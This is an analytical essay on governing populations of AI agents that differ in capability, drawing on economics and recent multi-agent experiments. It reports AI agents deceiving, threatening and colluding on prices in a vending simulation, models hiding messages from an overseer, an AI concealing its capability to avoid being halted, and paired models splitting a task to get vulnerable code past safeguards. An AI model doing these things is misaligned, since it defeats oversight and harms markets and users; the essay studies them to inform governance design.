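# Governing populations of AI agents that differ in capability

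## Agents, rules and differences in capability

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps. Companies use agents to write software, process claims and answer customers, and agents from different companies are starting to deal with one another. A population is a group of agents subject to the same set of rules. It is uniform if its agents all run on the same model or have about the same capability, and mixed if they run on different models or differ in capability. Open markets will tend to be mixed, since nobody can make every participant buy the same software. In a mixed population, a rule or check that suits some agents may not suit the rest.

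Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation that the company Andon Labs maintains, has a small population of agents that run on different models but compete on identical terms. In each run, usually four agents each operate a vending-machine business at a shared location for a simulated year. Every agent starts with 500 dollars, pays 2 dollars a day to operate, and drops out after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. Agents set their own prices, buy stock from suppliers, see their rivals' prices and stock levels, and can send each other private emails, money or goods. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails from 20 runs involving 13 leading models. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business and did not mention honesty or collusion. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their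 factual claims against the simulator's records. By this count, 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. In one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival running Gemini 3 Pro to align prices and charge 3 dollars for water.

How the operator of this market could stop such emails depends on what the agents can do, what they are allowed to do and what they tend to do.

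### Capability, permission and disposition

Capability is what an agent can do with its model, tools and computing time, whether or not it is allowed to. Permission is what it is allowed to do, even if it lacks the capability. Disposition is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, uses the single term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can reach. The term is useful to an engineer who wants to know what an agent might affect, but it doesn't show a rule-maker whether an agent is unable to empty an account or only forbidden to.

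Agents that run the same model can still differ in what the rules allow them to do. In the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents draw on a shared resource over twelve rounds, and some act earlier or are allowed to take more. All agents in a group run the same model, so they are unequal only in the positions the experimenters assigned them. The cooperation that models showed among equals did not carry over to these unequal groups.

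*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on agents that differed in disposition but not obviously in capability. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Two copies without this extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised copy had learned a convention that works when all drivers follow it, so neither was the worse driver.

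Capability is the hardest of the three to vary alone. The best way to isolate it would be to give one of two identical agents more time or better tools. Comparing a large model with a small one comes fairly close, though size may also affect how a model tends to behave. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a pricing experiment that paired a model of 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) with one of 14 billion. Prices rose almost as far above the competitive level as they did with models of the same size, but took much longer to get there, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

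The vending agents give some reason to doubt that greater capability brings a worse disposition. Li and colleagues ranked the models by the profit each made when it ran a business with no rivals, and this rank did not predict how often a model sent misaligned emails. Circumstances mattered more, and the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after an agent had received one and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. With at most thirteen models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to pass the usual significance test, so the lack of a significant correlation with rank is evidence against a strong link but does not rule out a moderate one.

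### Four tools of governance

The operator of a market like this one can write rules on conduct, monitor the agents, punish those that break the rules, and limit who gets access to what.

A rule on conduct requires or forbids particular actions, such as proposing a common price. Its designer must assume that every agent can work out what the rule requires in a given case, and tends to comply even when breaking it would benefit the agent. Some agents do respond to plain instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prompts to avoid collusion changed how agents running GPT-5-mini behaved. But agents can also arrive at high prices simply by watching one another, which a ban on price-fixing emails would not prevent.

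Monitoring means that an overseer, either a person or another AI system, checks what the agents do. The designer must assume that the overseer sees the conduct that matters, understands it and keeps pace with it. Each of these assumptions can fail. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who face more decisions than they can read and approve them by reflex. Understanding fails when there is a large capability gap, meaning a difference in capability between two agents or between an agent and its overseer. It can also fail without such a gap. Hammond and colleagues recount an experiment in which one model hid a message for another inside innocent-looking text that an equally capable overseer was reading. GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 got its message through unnoticed 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 26 per cent of the time.

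Sanctions include fines, suspension and a bad reputation. A designer who relies on them assumes that someone can identify the offender, that the offender has something to lose, and that the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does. Reid and colleagues doubt that human deterrents transfer, because agents' identities are short-lived and nobody can dismiss an agent or hold it liable in a way that matters to it. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name. A sanction may still work through the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts, if a record links the two. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a summary of discussions at a retreat in June 2024, treats the ability to identify agents, and to track and respond to unwanted behaviour, as a precondition of governing them at all.

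Access limits keep some agents away from certain tools, data or markets. For example, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would ensure agents deal only with others of similar capability, as a remedy for unequal bargaining. The designer of an access limit must assume that measured capability matches real capability and that agents cannot get around the limit by working together.

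The first half of that assumption seems doubtful in the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). An AI is highly capable with probability μ and, independently, misaligned with probability π. People observe how capable it appears and decide whether to halt it. Letting a highly capable AI continue gives them a payoff of A > 0 if it is aligned and B < 0 if it is misaligned. By assumption, the average payoff, (1 − π)A + πB, is negative, so people halt any AI they know is highly capable, and a highly capable AI that reveals its capability gets nothing.

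The AI can instead hide its capability, which reduces its payoff by ζ. An evaluation detects this with probability η. For a misaligned AI, hiding is worth (1 − η)V − ζ, where V is what the AI gains if people let it continue. Hiding is therefore worthwhile whenever η is less than 1 − ζ/V. If V is ten times ζ, an evaluation must catch at least nine in ten AIs that hide their capability to remove the incentive to hide. An aligned AI has even more reason to hide, because it also puts some weight on the benefit A that people would receive. A capability cut-off thus rewards every capable agent for looking weak, whether it is aligned or misaligned.

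All of this depends on people halting every capable system. If the limit instead allowed capable agents to operate under stricter terms, they would have less to gain by hiding their capability.

There is experimental evidence that two models can be harmful together even when each would pass a test alone. Hammond and colleagues report work by Jones and others, who paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that has lost its safeguards. Each model alone produced vulnerable code in less than 3 per cent of attempts. When the researchers split the task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the strong model, Claude 3 Opus, and the rest to the weak one, a version of Llama 2, the success rate was 43 per cent.

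### Where differences in capability come from

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's activity as a cycle. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons, makes a plan, and acts through a tool. It then stores the result and begins again. Two agents can differ at any of these steps, so the model is only one source of difference.

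Agents also differ in their tools. Reid and colleagues distinguish the model from the harness, the software that turns its output into actions and feeds back the results, and from the scaffold, which adds tools, memory or planning aids. The same model can do more with a good harness and scaffold. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes high-quality scaffolding as complex and concentrated among a few providers. The paper also counts the number of agents as an advantage in itself, since someone with a hundred mediocre negotiating agents may do better than someone with one good one.

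Agents can also differ in capability because of how long they reason. Many recent models do better if they compute for longer before they answer, and the user pays for the extra computation. Two customers of the same company can therefore use agents of unequal capability at the same time. Hammond and colleagues point out that money translates into performance much more directly this way than it does with an ordinary subscription.

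Private information can change what an agent gets out of a negotiation without making the agent any smarter. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this with a supplier and a purchaser who bargain with each other. In the mildest version, the supplier has a vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry. In a stronger version, the supplier knows this for certain and also knows that there is no other supplier. In the strongest, it also sees the most that the purchaser can pay. Large information advantages led to exploitation, and moderate ones could make the market fail.

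A register that recorded only which model each agent runs on would miss all of this. A single score for each agent would also be inadequate, because Reid and colleagues describe the capabilities of current agents as "jagged", meaning strong in some domains and weak in others. For example, one agent may program better than another but negotiate worse.

### Unlike agents in research on multi-agent risk

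In September 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation observed that work on multi-agent systems mostly covered agents of similar capability, that interactions between agents of different capability were understudied, and that governance frameworks did not discuss them. Researchers have since been slow to study the problem directly.

Hammond and colleagues produced the broadest survey of the field five months later. They sort failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals end up worse off than they need to be) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). They also list seven risk factors, including information asymmetries, selection pressures and problems of commitment and trust. Unequal capability is not one of the seven, but it comes up in the discussion of deception, which a disparity in model size may make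 easier, and under ethics, where they worry that stronger or more numerous agents will exploit weaker ones until "might makes right".

By August 2026, Reid and colleagues had listed "information and capability asymmetries" as a separate risk factor for agents from several organisations that share one set of rules. They expect the stronger agent to be better able to find a flaw in the weaker one and build a strategy around it. They suggest controls such as standards of conduct, human approval of large or irreversible deals, cancellation periods and reputation systems. These are sensible, but none varies with the size of the gap in capability. Their three-tier scheme also sorts deployments by how much governance the parties share, regardless of how capable the agents are.

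*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* cites early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably in negotiations. Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable vending agents singled out weaker ones for misaligned emails. These findings are compatible because the first concerns who gets the better deal, while the second concerns who lies, threatens or manipulates. A weak agent can accept a poor price from an honest counterpart, and a rule against deception would not help it in that case.

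### Limits of the experiments

Most experiments on mixed populations use models much weaker than the strongest of late 2026. Some of those described above used GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and the pricing study relied mainly on models small enough to run on a modest server. This probably biases the results differently for each type of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals. Older results may therefore overstate the danger of misunderstanding and understate the danger of skilful exploitation.

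A second difficulty is that models differ in more than capability. A strong model from one company and a weak model from another also differ in training data, habits and style, so an experiment that pairs them cannot establish which difference produced the result. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested pairs of agents that had to coordinate. Two copies of one model do badly at this when each tries to predict the other, because each predicts its own move. Replacing one copy with a model from a different family improved every standard method of coordination. A weaker model from the same family broke the symmetry just as well, but no standard method did significantly better than it had with identical agents. A different partner helped only when it was also capable. Someone who had run only the first comparison might have recommended mixing models as a general remedy.

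## Why a rule fitted to one population can fail on another

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was designed for or tested on. This happens to a spam filter trained on last year's email whenever spammers change their habits. Population shift is a distribution shift in the agents that a rule governs.

Let W(R, P) be the welfare that a designer expects when rule R governs population P. The designer picks the rule R* that maximises W(R, P). Later, the same rule governs a different population, P′. The loss from the shift is

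L = max W(R, P′) − W(R*, P′),

where the maximum is over all the rules the designer could have chosen.

This definition compares R* with the best rule for the new population, P′, and ignores how well R* did on the old one, because P′ may be harder to govern. Welfare can then fall without any loss as defined here, since no other rule would have done better. Welfare can also rise while the loss is large, if the new agents are so productive that a better rule would have raised it much more.

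Such a loss can happen in three ways. First, the mix of agents may change, with more of some kinds and fewer of others, while each kind behaves under R* as before. If there are n agents of a given kind and each contributes w(R) on average, W is the sum of n × w(R) over all kinds. A designer who has tested each kind separately can then calculate the effect of a new mix from this sum.

Agents may also respond to the rule itself, and then how they behaved under an old rule is a poor guide to how they will behave under a new one. They may change one another's behavior too. Each agent's contribution then depends on which other agents are present, so no number of tests on uniform populations can show how a mixed one will behave.

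### A fine that deters only the weak

Suppose an agent gains 2 by breaking a market's rule and the fine is 10. The market has 95 weak agents and 5 strong ones. When they break the rule, the overseer catches the weak agents half the time but the strong agents only a tenth of the time, because they hide their violations better. All 100 have the same disposition and differ only in capability, since each breaks the rule whenever it expects to gain by doing so.

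A strong agent breaks the rule every time, because it gains 2 and expects a fine of only 1. An operator who looks at averages will still think the rule is safe. Weak agents make up 95% of the population and expect a fine of 5, so the average expected fine is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8, more than twice the gain.

Suppose a strong agent gains 2 by cheating and is caught 10 per cent of the time. Deterring it takes a fine above 20, since 0.1 × 20 = 2. Suppose also that overseers wrongly fine honest weak agents 4 per cent of the time, and that taking part in the market is worth 0.8 to a weak agent. A fine of 25 then costs an honest weak agent 1 on average, so it leaves the market. Any fine high enough to deter the strong agent has the same effect, because wrongful fines cost a weak agent more than 0.8 on average once the fine exceeds 20. This calculation assumes that strong agents can always prove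 their innocence. If overseers wrongly fined them 4 per cent of the time too, they would gain less from honesty, and the fine would have to exceed about 33.

To measure the loss, suppose each violation does 3 units of harm to others. Welfare is then what weak agents gain from taking part, minus the total harm from violations. It leaves out fines because they only transfer money, and strong agents' gains from taking part because these are the same under either fine. The proceeds of breaking the rule are given no weight.

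| Rule | 100 weak | 95 weak, 5 strong | 78 weak, 22 strong | 5 weak, 95 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 for all | 80 | 61 | −3.6 | −281 |
| Fine of 25 for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 for weak, 25 for strong | 80 | 76 | 62.4 | 4 |

When five strong agents replace five weak ones, welfare under the fine of 10 falls from 80 to 61. If the operator must set one fine for everybody, the loss from keeping this fine is zero, because no single fine does better than 61. The fine of 10 remains as good as any until there are 22 strong agents, when a fine that drives out all the weak ones gives higher welfare. If the operator could set separate fines, the loss from keeping the fine of 10 would be 15 with only five strong agents. The loss therefore depends on which rules are available as well as on who the agents are.

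Economists who study law enforcement have found the same conflict among people. According to *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (1993), if everybody is equally easy to catch, the best sanction is the largest possible one. The argument goes back to Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1968 that a high fine lets the authorities spend less on catching people. This argument can fail when some people are harder to catch than others and the authorities learn how hard only after an arrest, or never.

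*Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment* adds that better detection can be preferable to a large fine. In the example, an overseer that caught strong agents slightly more than a fifth of the time could keep the fine at 10. No honest weak agent would leave if the closer scrutiny did not produce more wrongful fines.

### Separate terms for strong agents

The law already varies its penalties with the likelihood of detection to some extent. *Six Degrees of Graduation* (Raskolnikov, 2019) lists six dimensions along which legal sanctions vary, including the likelihood of detection, the offender's history and the offender's efforts to comply.

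In the example, separate fines work very well if the operator can tell which agents are strong. But if agents classify themselves, a strong agent will register as weak, break the rule and make a net gain of 1. Separate fines therefore work only if passing as weak is impossible or costs more than 1. Some organisations already sort agents into tiers by capability, and any such scheme has to meet a similar condition.

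A government that wants to tax ability has this problem too. *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees, 1971) models a person of ability n who works for time y as earning ny. The government sees earnings but not ability or time worked, so a talented person can work less and look untalented. If the government could see ability, the best policy in Mirrlees's examples would leave talented people worse off than less talented people. An income tax cannot do that, because talented people would respond by earning less, so the best income tax has to leave them well enough off that they don't want to pass as less able.

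The operator of the market can use this idea by, for example, letting each agent choose between ordinary terms, with a fine of 10, and strict terms, with a fine of 40 and a bonus of 1.1. A strong agent that accepts the strict terms will obey the rule and collect 1.1, more than the 1 it would make by passing as weak. A weak agent on strict terms would collect the bonus but lose 1.6 to wrongful fines, for a net loss of 0.5, so it prefers the ordinary terms, on which it loses only 0.4. The operator pays 5.5 for the five bonuses and prevents harm of 15, without having to measure any agent's capability.

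The menu works only because honest strong agents expect to lose less to the overseer's wrongful fines. If those fines fell equally on both kinds, any bonus that attracted the strong agents would also attract the weak ones. The menu still works if the proportions of the two kinds change, but it fails if a stronger kind arrives. An agent that the overseer caught only one time in twenty would expect to make 1.5 by passing as weak, so it would turn down the 1.1.

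Mirrlees's tax schedule is more fragile because the best tax is sensitive to how ability is distributed. He assumes that the government knows this distribution, even though it cannot see any one person's ability. With a spread of ability that he considered realistic, practically everyone works under the best schedule. When the spread is much wider, the best tax rates are high and 27 per cent of people do not work. A government that kept the first schedule for the second population would apply the wrong tax even if everyone behaved exactly as the model assumes.

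As a remedy, Mirrlees also suggests taxing people on hours worked as well as income, since the two together reveal ability. The operator of an AI market could similarly record how much computing time an agent uses as well as what it achieves. However, an agent could waste computing time to look less able.

### When agents respond to the rule

The operator in the example knows that the overseer catches weak agents half the time. That figure must come from past conduct under the rules in force at the time.

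In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed why this is a problem. Governments of the time compared policies with statistical models of the economy, which had roughly the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy and ε is chance. The parameters θ describe how people behave, such as how much of their income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and then held it fixed while comparing different policies x. Lucas objected that people decide how to behave based partly on the policy they expect. A change in the policy rule therefore changes θ, so a comparison that holds θ fixed is invalid.

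In one of Lucas's examples, each seller sees the price of its own good but not the general level of prices. When its price rises, the seller cannot tell whether demand for its good has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. As a result, output in the data is higher when inflation is higher. If a government tried to exploit this pattern by raising inflation permanently, sellers would come to expect the higher rate, and output would return to its usual path.

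Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting. He argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. A monitor's track record has the same limitation. Suppose that the overseer catches weak agents half the time by reading their emails, and that it achieved this rate when nothing depended on what the emails said. Once a fine depends on them, the agents have a reason to write differently. The fine of 10 will deter weak agents only as long as the overseer catches more than 24 per cent of their violations. (The break-even rate is 24 rather than 20 per cent because an honest weak agent faces a 4 per cent risk of a fine anyway.)

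The designer fits the rule to P, but the rule produces a new population P(R), in which the same agents behave differently. One response is to look for a rule that is best for the population it produces. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes research on this approach, which is called performative prediction. Repeatedly refitting the rule to the agents' latest behavior can lead to such a rule, but only under certain conditions, and this research assumes that behavior changes smoothly as the rule changes. The market in the example violates this assumption, since all 95 weak agents leave at once when the fine passes 20.

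The Lucas critique assumes that people make the best decisions they can, given what they expect. An AI agent running on a fixed model may not make optimal decisions, and may never find out that the rule has changed. Even so, a designer can't rely on the population staying the same, because owners can rewrite an agent's instructions, developers can retrain the model, and customers can switch to whichever agent does best under the new rule. Switching changes the population's behavior even if no single agent changes. Assuming too much skill is also risky. Podimata describes work by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021), who found that standard methods for anticipating perfectly calculated responses are brittle when the responses are only roughly calculated.

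Lucas thought that people's responses would be easiest to predict if the government announced its rules and people understood them. Ghalme and colleagues (2021; also surveyed by Podimata) compared published tests with hidden ones and found that publication sometimes helps the designer for much the same reason, even though agents might game the test.

### Tests that some agents can game more cheaply

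Strategic classification is the study of tests whose subjects can change their own scores. A designer publishes a test, the subjects decide whether raising their scores is worth the effort, and the designer sets the pass mark with this in mind.

Suppose a market wants to admit agents whose quality is at least 50. Weak agents can inflate their scores by up to 2 points, and strong ones by up to 10. If all the agents are weak, a cutoff of 52 sorts them perfectly, because an agent of quality 50 can just reach it and nobody below 50 can. If all are strong, a cutoff of 60 does the same. Gaming therefore doesn't reduce accuracy when all the agents are equally capable and the designer knows how capable they are. Hardt and colleagues proved a more general result in 2016. They showed that the designer can get close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of cost functions, provided the function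 is the same for everybody.

In a mixed population, a cutoff of 52 admits strong agents with a quality of only 42. A cutoff of 60 keeps them out, but it also excludes qualified weak agents with a quality between 50 and 58. A cutoff in between leads to both kinds of error. At 55, unqualified strong agents with a quality between 45 and 50 get in, and qualified weak agents with a quality between 50 and 53 stay out. Moving the cutoff between 52 and 60 only changes who benefits and who suffers, because the two ranges of error always add up to 8 points.

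Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern is general. Each group has a cutoff that would classify its members perfectly, and every cutoff worth considering lies between those two. The only mistakes in that range are admitting unqualified members of the group that can game more easily and excluding qualified members of the other group. These mistakes remain even if the designer knows exactly how hard gaming is for each group, as long as the same test has to apply to both. The result also holds for tests that combine several measures, at least if the difficulty of gaming rises linearly with the change in each measure.

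The best single cutoff for a population depends on its mix of weak and strong agents. Suppose the correct cutoff is 52 for weak agents and 60 for strong ones, quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100 in both groups, and wrongly accepting an agent is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. With 95 weak agents and 5 strong ones, the best single cutoff is 52, which misjudges an average of 0.4 agents per hundred. If the proportions are reversed, a cutoff of 52 misjudges 7.6 per hundred, while a cutoff of 60 misjudges only 0.4.

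Counting mistakes leaves out the costs that qualified agents incur to pass. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the social burden. They prove that if gaming costs one group κ times as much as another, and their qualified members are otherwise alike, the difference in burden is κ − 1 times the burden on the group with lower costs. Raising the cutoff can therefore never narrow the gap. In the example, κ is 5 because 2 points cost a weak agent as much as 10 points cost a strong one. If that cost is set to 1, an agent of quality 50 facing a cutoff of 52 incurs a cost of 0.2 to pass if it is strong and 1 if it is weak. At a cutoff of 60, the strong agent's cost is 1 and the weak agent's would be 5, which is more than admission is worth to the weak agent.

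Milli and colleagues also looked at 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, and a higher cutoff widened the gap in burden between them. The data do not show whether raising a score is harder for one group than the other, so Milli and colleagues had to assume values for that difficulty.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the weaker group's costs can leave both groups worse off. In one of their examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, the designer first sets a cutoff of about 0.40, which makes no errors on the disadvantaged group but is lenient towards the other. The designer then offers to pay 44 per cent of the disadvantaged group's costs. Since these candidates can now reach higher scores, the best cutoff for the designer rises to about 0.55. Some qualified members of the subsidised group now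 fail, and those who pass pay more than before despite the subsidy. The other group also loses, and only the designer gains. The harm comes from combining the subsidy with a new cutoff, so a designer who kept the cutoff fixed would avoid it. The same reasoning would apply to a market that gave weak agents better tools for passing a certification test and then made the test harder.

A higher score sometimes reflects real improvement, though all these results treat it as fake. Podimata gives the example of a borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score and becomes more creditworthy as a result. Likewise, an agent may really become better when its owner improves its software to pass a test. If all ten of a strong agent's extra points came from real improvement, it would be fine to admit the agent.

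### When agents change one another's conduct

In the examples so far, each agent decides for itself. Suppose instead that one of the strong agents sells its method of hiding violations to the weak ones. With the fine at 10, a weak agent that uses the method gains 2 and expects to pay 1 in fines. Honesty costs it 0.4 in wrongful fines, so it would pay up to 1.4 for the method. If all the weak agents buy it, violations rise from 5 to 100 and welfare falls from 61 to −224, even though the mix of agents and the rule are unchanged. An operator who had tested the weak agents on their own would have concluded that a fine of 10 was more than enough.

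People already share methods of this kind. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who told one another in private chat groups how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Because such knowledge takes time to spread, Milli and colleagues suggest starting with a cutoff that ignores gaming and raising it gradually. Honest candidates then don't face a high cutoff before it is necessary, but the designer has to guess how fast the knowledge is spreading.

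In a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022), which Podimata describes, agents don't know the rule and try to infer it from the experience of others in their own group. Some groups learn more than others, and the quality of some groups can decline even when the designer chooses the rule that is best for overall welfare.

Agents can influence each other without trading anything. In the vending-machine simulation, agents were more likely to send a misaligned email after they had received one. Much else was happening in the market, so this correlation doesn't prove that one email caused the next. If receiving such emails does cause agents to send them, a few badly behaved agents could make a population worse by more than their own misconduct. To find out, researchers have to test a rule on mixed populations as well as on each model alone.

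### Rules that need no knowledge of the population

Some rules seem to avoid these problems because they work whoever the agents are. The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bids more than the item is worth to it, it wins extra auctions only when the price is above that value. If it bids less, it loses only auctions it could have won at a price below that value. Every bidder therefore does best to bid its true value, however many rivals it has and however clever they are.

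The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, shows that not every rule needs fitting to a population, but it does have conditions. Bidders must know what the item is worth to them. If a weak agent believes that an item worth 60 is worth 100, and the next bid is 80, it wins the auction and loses 20. The bidders must also act separately. If three of them value an item at 100, 90 and 40, the winner pays 90. If the first two agree that the second will stay away, the winner pays 40 and they can share the 50 saved. Finally, a seller who cares about revenue will want to set a minimum price, which again requires knowing what the bidders are likely to pay.

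Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for agents with private information. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris criticised the field for assuming that the designer and the agents have too much knowledge in common, and compared two standards for a rule. Under the interim standard, honesty is each agent's best policy on average, given its beliefs about the others. Under the stricter ex post standard, honesty would still be its best policy if it learned everything the others know, as long as they are honest too. A rule that meets the ex post standard works whatever the agents believe about one another.

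Bergemann and Morris find that a designer who wants to meet the interim standard for all possible beliefs has to meet the ex post standard in some settings, but not in general. It is necessary, for example, when an agent's gain from money is proportional to the amount and the designer can impose any payments. Some of the exceptions arise when the payments have to balance. A designer who considers only rules that meet the ex post standard may therefore overlook others that would have worked just as widely.

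Robustness of this kind protects much less against mistakes about what agents can do than against mistakes about what they believe. The designer still has to know which moves are open to the agents, and the agents have to be able to see that honesty is in their interest. If a strong agent can read the other sealed bids or enter under several names, the designer has analysed a different game from the one the agents are playing.

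Hard limits on access depend even less on how agents think. An agent without credentials for an account cannot empty it, whatever its disposition. But these limits have to hold against the most capable agent that will ever encounter them, and against combinations of models, such as the strong and weak models that wrote vulnerable code together.

Whether a hard limit is worth having also depends on the population. Suppose the market operator makes violations impossible with a limit that also blocks some honest work, leaving every agent 0.5 worse off. With 95 weak agents and 5 strong ones, welfare is 26, compared with 61 under the fine of 10. The limit becomes the better choice once there are 17 strong agents. It prevents violations in any population, but an operator who doesn't know the population can't tell whether this outweighs the lost work.

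A designer who cannot find out the mix of weak and strong agents can choose the rule whose worst result is least bad. For the admission test, that rule is a cutoff of 56, which misjudges 4 agents in every hundred whatever the mix. If 95 per cent of the agents are strong, this is about half as many as a cutoff of 52 would misjudge, but ten times as many as the best cutoff for that mix would.

Podimata describes a more general method by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), which minimises the worst result over a range of possible gaming costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also show that a designer who assumes a single cost has no useful guarantee unless that assumption is exactly right. A designer who uses a range has to be right only about its limits, but that can be difficult when agents are improving. The cutoff of 56 assumes that no agent can inflate its score by more than 10 points, so an agent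 that could inflate its score by 20 would be admitted with a quality of 36.

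## Five loss-sharing rules tested on seven model populations

The fines and cutoffs discussed above applied to invented agents, so they show how a rule can fail on a new population but not how badly rules fail with real models. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) measured this for one kind of rule. In institutional red-teaming, the experimenter changes one of the rules that agents work under, keeps the agents, their goal and their task the same, and attributes any change in the outcome to that rule. Red-teaming usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

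Chen's rule determines who bears the loss when a group of agents misses a shared target. Anyone who runs a team of agents has such a rule, even if only by default. After a failure, they might shut down one agent, cut its budget or give its work to another. In Chen's game, the agent that bears the loss drops out.

### How the game works

Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them, usually in unequal shares. They have three rounds to pay a threshold amount into a common fund. In each round, every remaining agent decides how much of what it has left to pay in, and the payments stay in the fund. The game ends in success as soon as the fund reaches the threshold. If it is still short after the third round, all remaining agents drop out. Each agent is told to survive and become the richest.

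The five rules differ in what happens when the fund is short after the first or second round:

- All-or-nothing: nobody drops out before the end.
- Random: one agent drops out, chosen by lot.
- Vote: the agents vote, and the one with the most votes drops out.
- Poorest out: the agent with the least left drops out.
- Richest out: the agent with the most left drops out.

An agent that drops out forfeits its remaining resources, so the group can no longer use them.

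Suppose agents A, B and C start with 1, 5 and 6 units, and the threshold is 10. B and C can reach it together, but no agent can reach it alone. If B and C each contribute 5 in the first round, all three survive. Now suppose nobody contributes in the first round. Under all-or-nothing, the group still has all 12 units and two more rounds. Under poorest out, A drops out, and B and C can still reach the threshold with their 11 units. Under richest out, C drops out and leaves A and B with 6 units between them, so the group is certain to fail. Under the random rule or the vote, the group can recover only if A is the one who drops out, which happens a third of the time under the random rule.

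The rules also give agents different reasons to hold back. Under poorest out, if B pays 5 and the others pay nothing, B has less left than A and drops out. As long as neither B nor C pays first, they are safe and A drops out instead. Waiting doesn't save B and C anything, since they still have to pay 10 units in the next round. Under richest out, C can protect itself by paying 2, which leaves B as the richest. B then drops out with 5 units, and the fund can never get above 7.

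Chen tried all 19 ways to divide 12 units among three agents in whole numbers, each with every threshold from 1 to 12, which gave 228 contexts. Seven language models played each context four to six times under each rule, for a total of 33,924 games. All the populations were uniform, and only the part of the prompt that stated the rule changed between rules.

### The safest rule depends on the model

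The table gives the percentage of agents that dropped out, averaged over all 228 contexts.

| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest out | Richest out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
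| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

The choice of rule makes a large difference for every model, from 22 percentage points between the best and worst rules for GPT-4.1 nano to 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the best rule for one model can be the worst for another. Richest out is the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for both Claude models and both GPT-4.1 models.

A designer who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose richest out. If the operator later replaced the agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, 58 per cent of them would drop out, compared with almost none under all-or-nothing. The loss from this population shift, as defined earlier, is 58 points. A designer who had tested only Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose all-or-nothing, and the loss from a later switch to Gemini 3 Pro would be 32 points.

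The agents' written reasoning suggests why this happens. Richest out can protect everybody if the richest agent can cover the whole shortfall and does so to save itself, as Gemini 3 Pro often did. In the games that GPT-4.1 mini failed, 55 per cent of the first-round explanations were about how to avoid being the richest. The group then fell just short, and the agent that dropped out took an average of 3.7 units with it. The survivors could still reach the threshold in only a third of cases, compared with 96 per cent under poorest out.

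The vote produced the widest range of results, from 8 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1. In the games GPT-5.1 failed, four out of five agents contributed nothing in the first round, and some explained that they were saving their resources to bargain with. Under the random rule, GPT-5.1 agents said in about half of their first-round explanations in failed games that contributing would not reduce their own risk of being drawn. That is true, but it ignores that nobody is drawn if the group reaches the threshold.

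Under all-or-nothing, an agent can wait and hope that the others will contribute at the end. Five models almost never failed this way. Gemini 3 Pro failed mostly at mid-range thresholds and did better again at the full 12 units, probably because an agent can't expect the others to make up its share when the group needs every unit.

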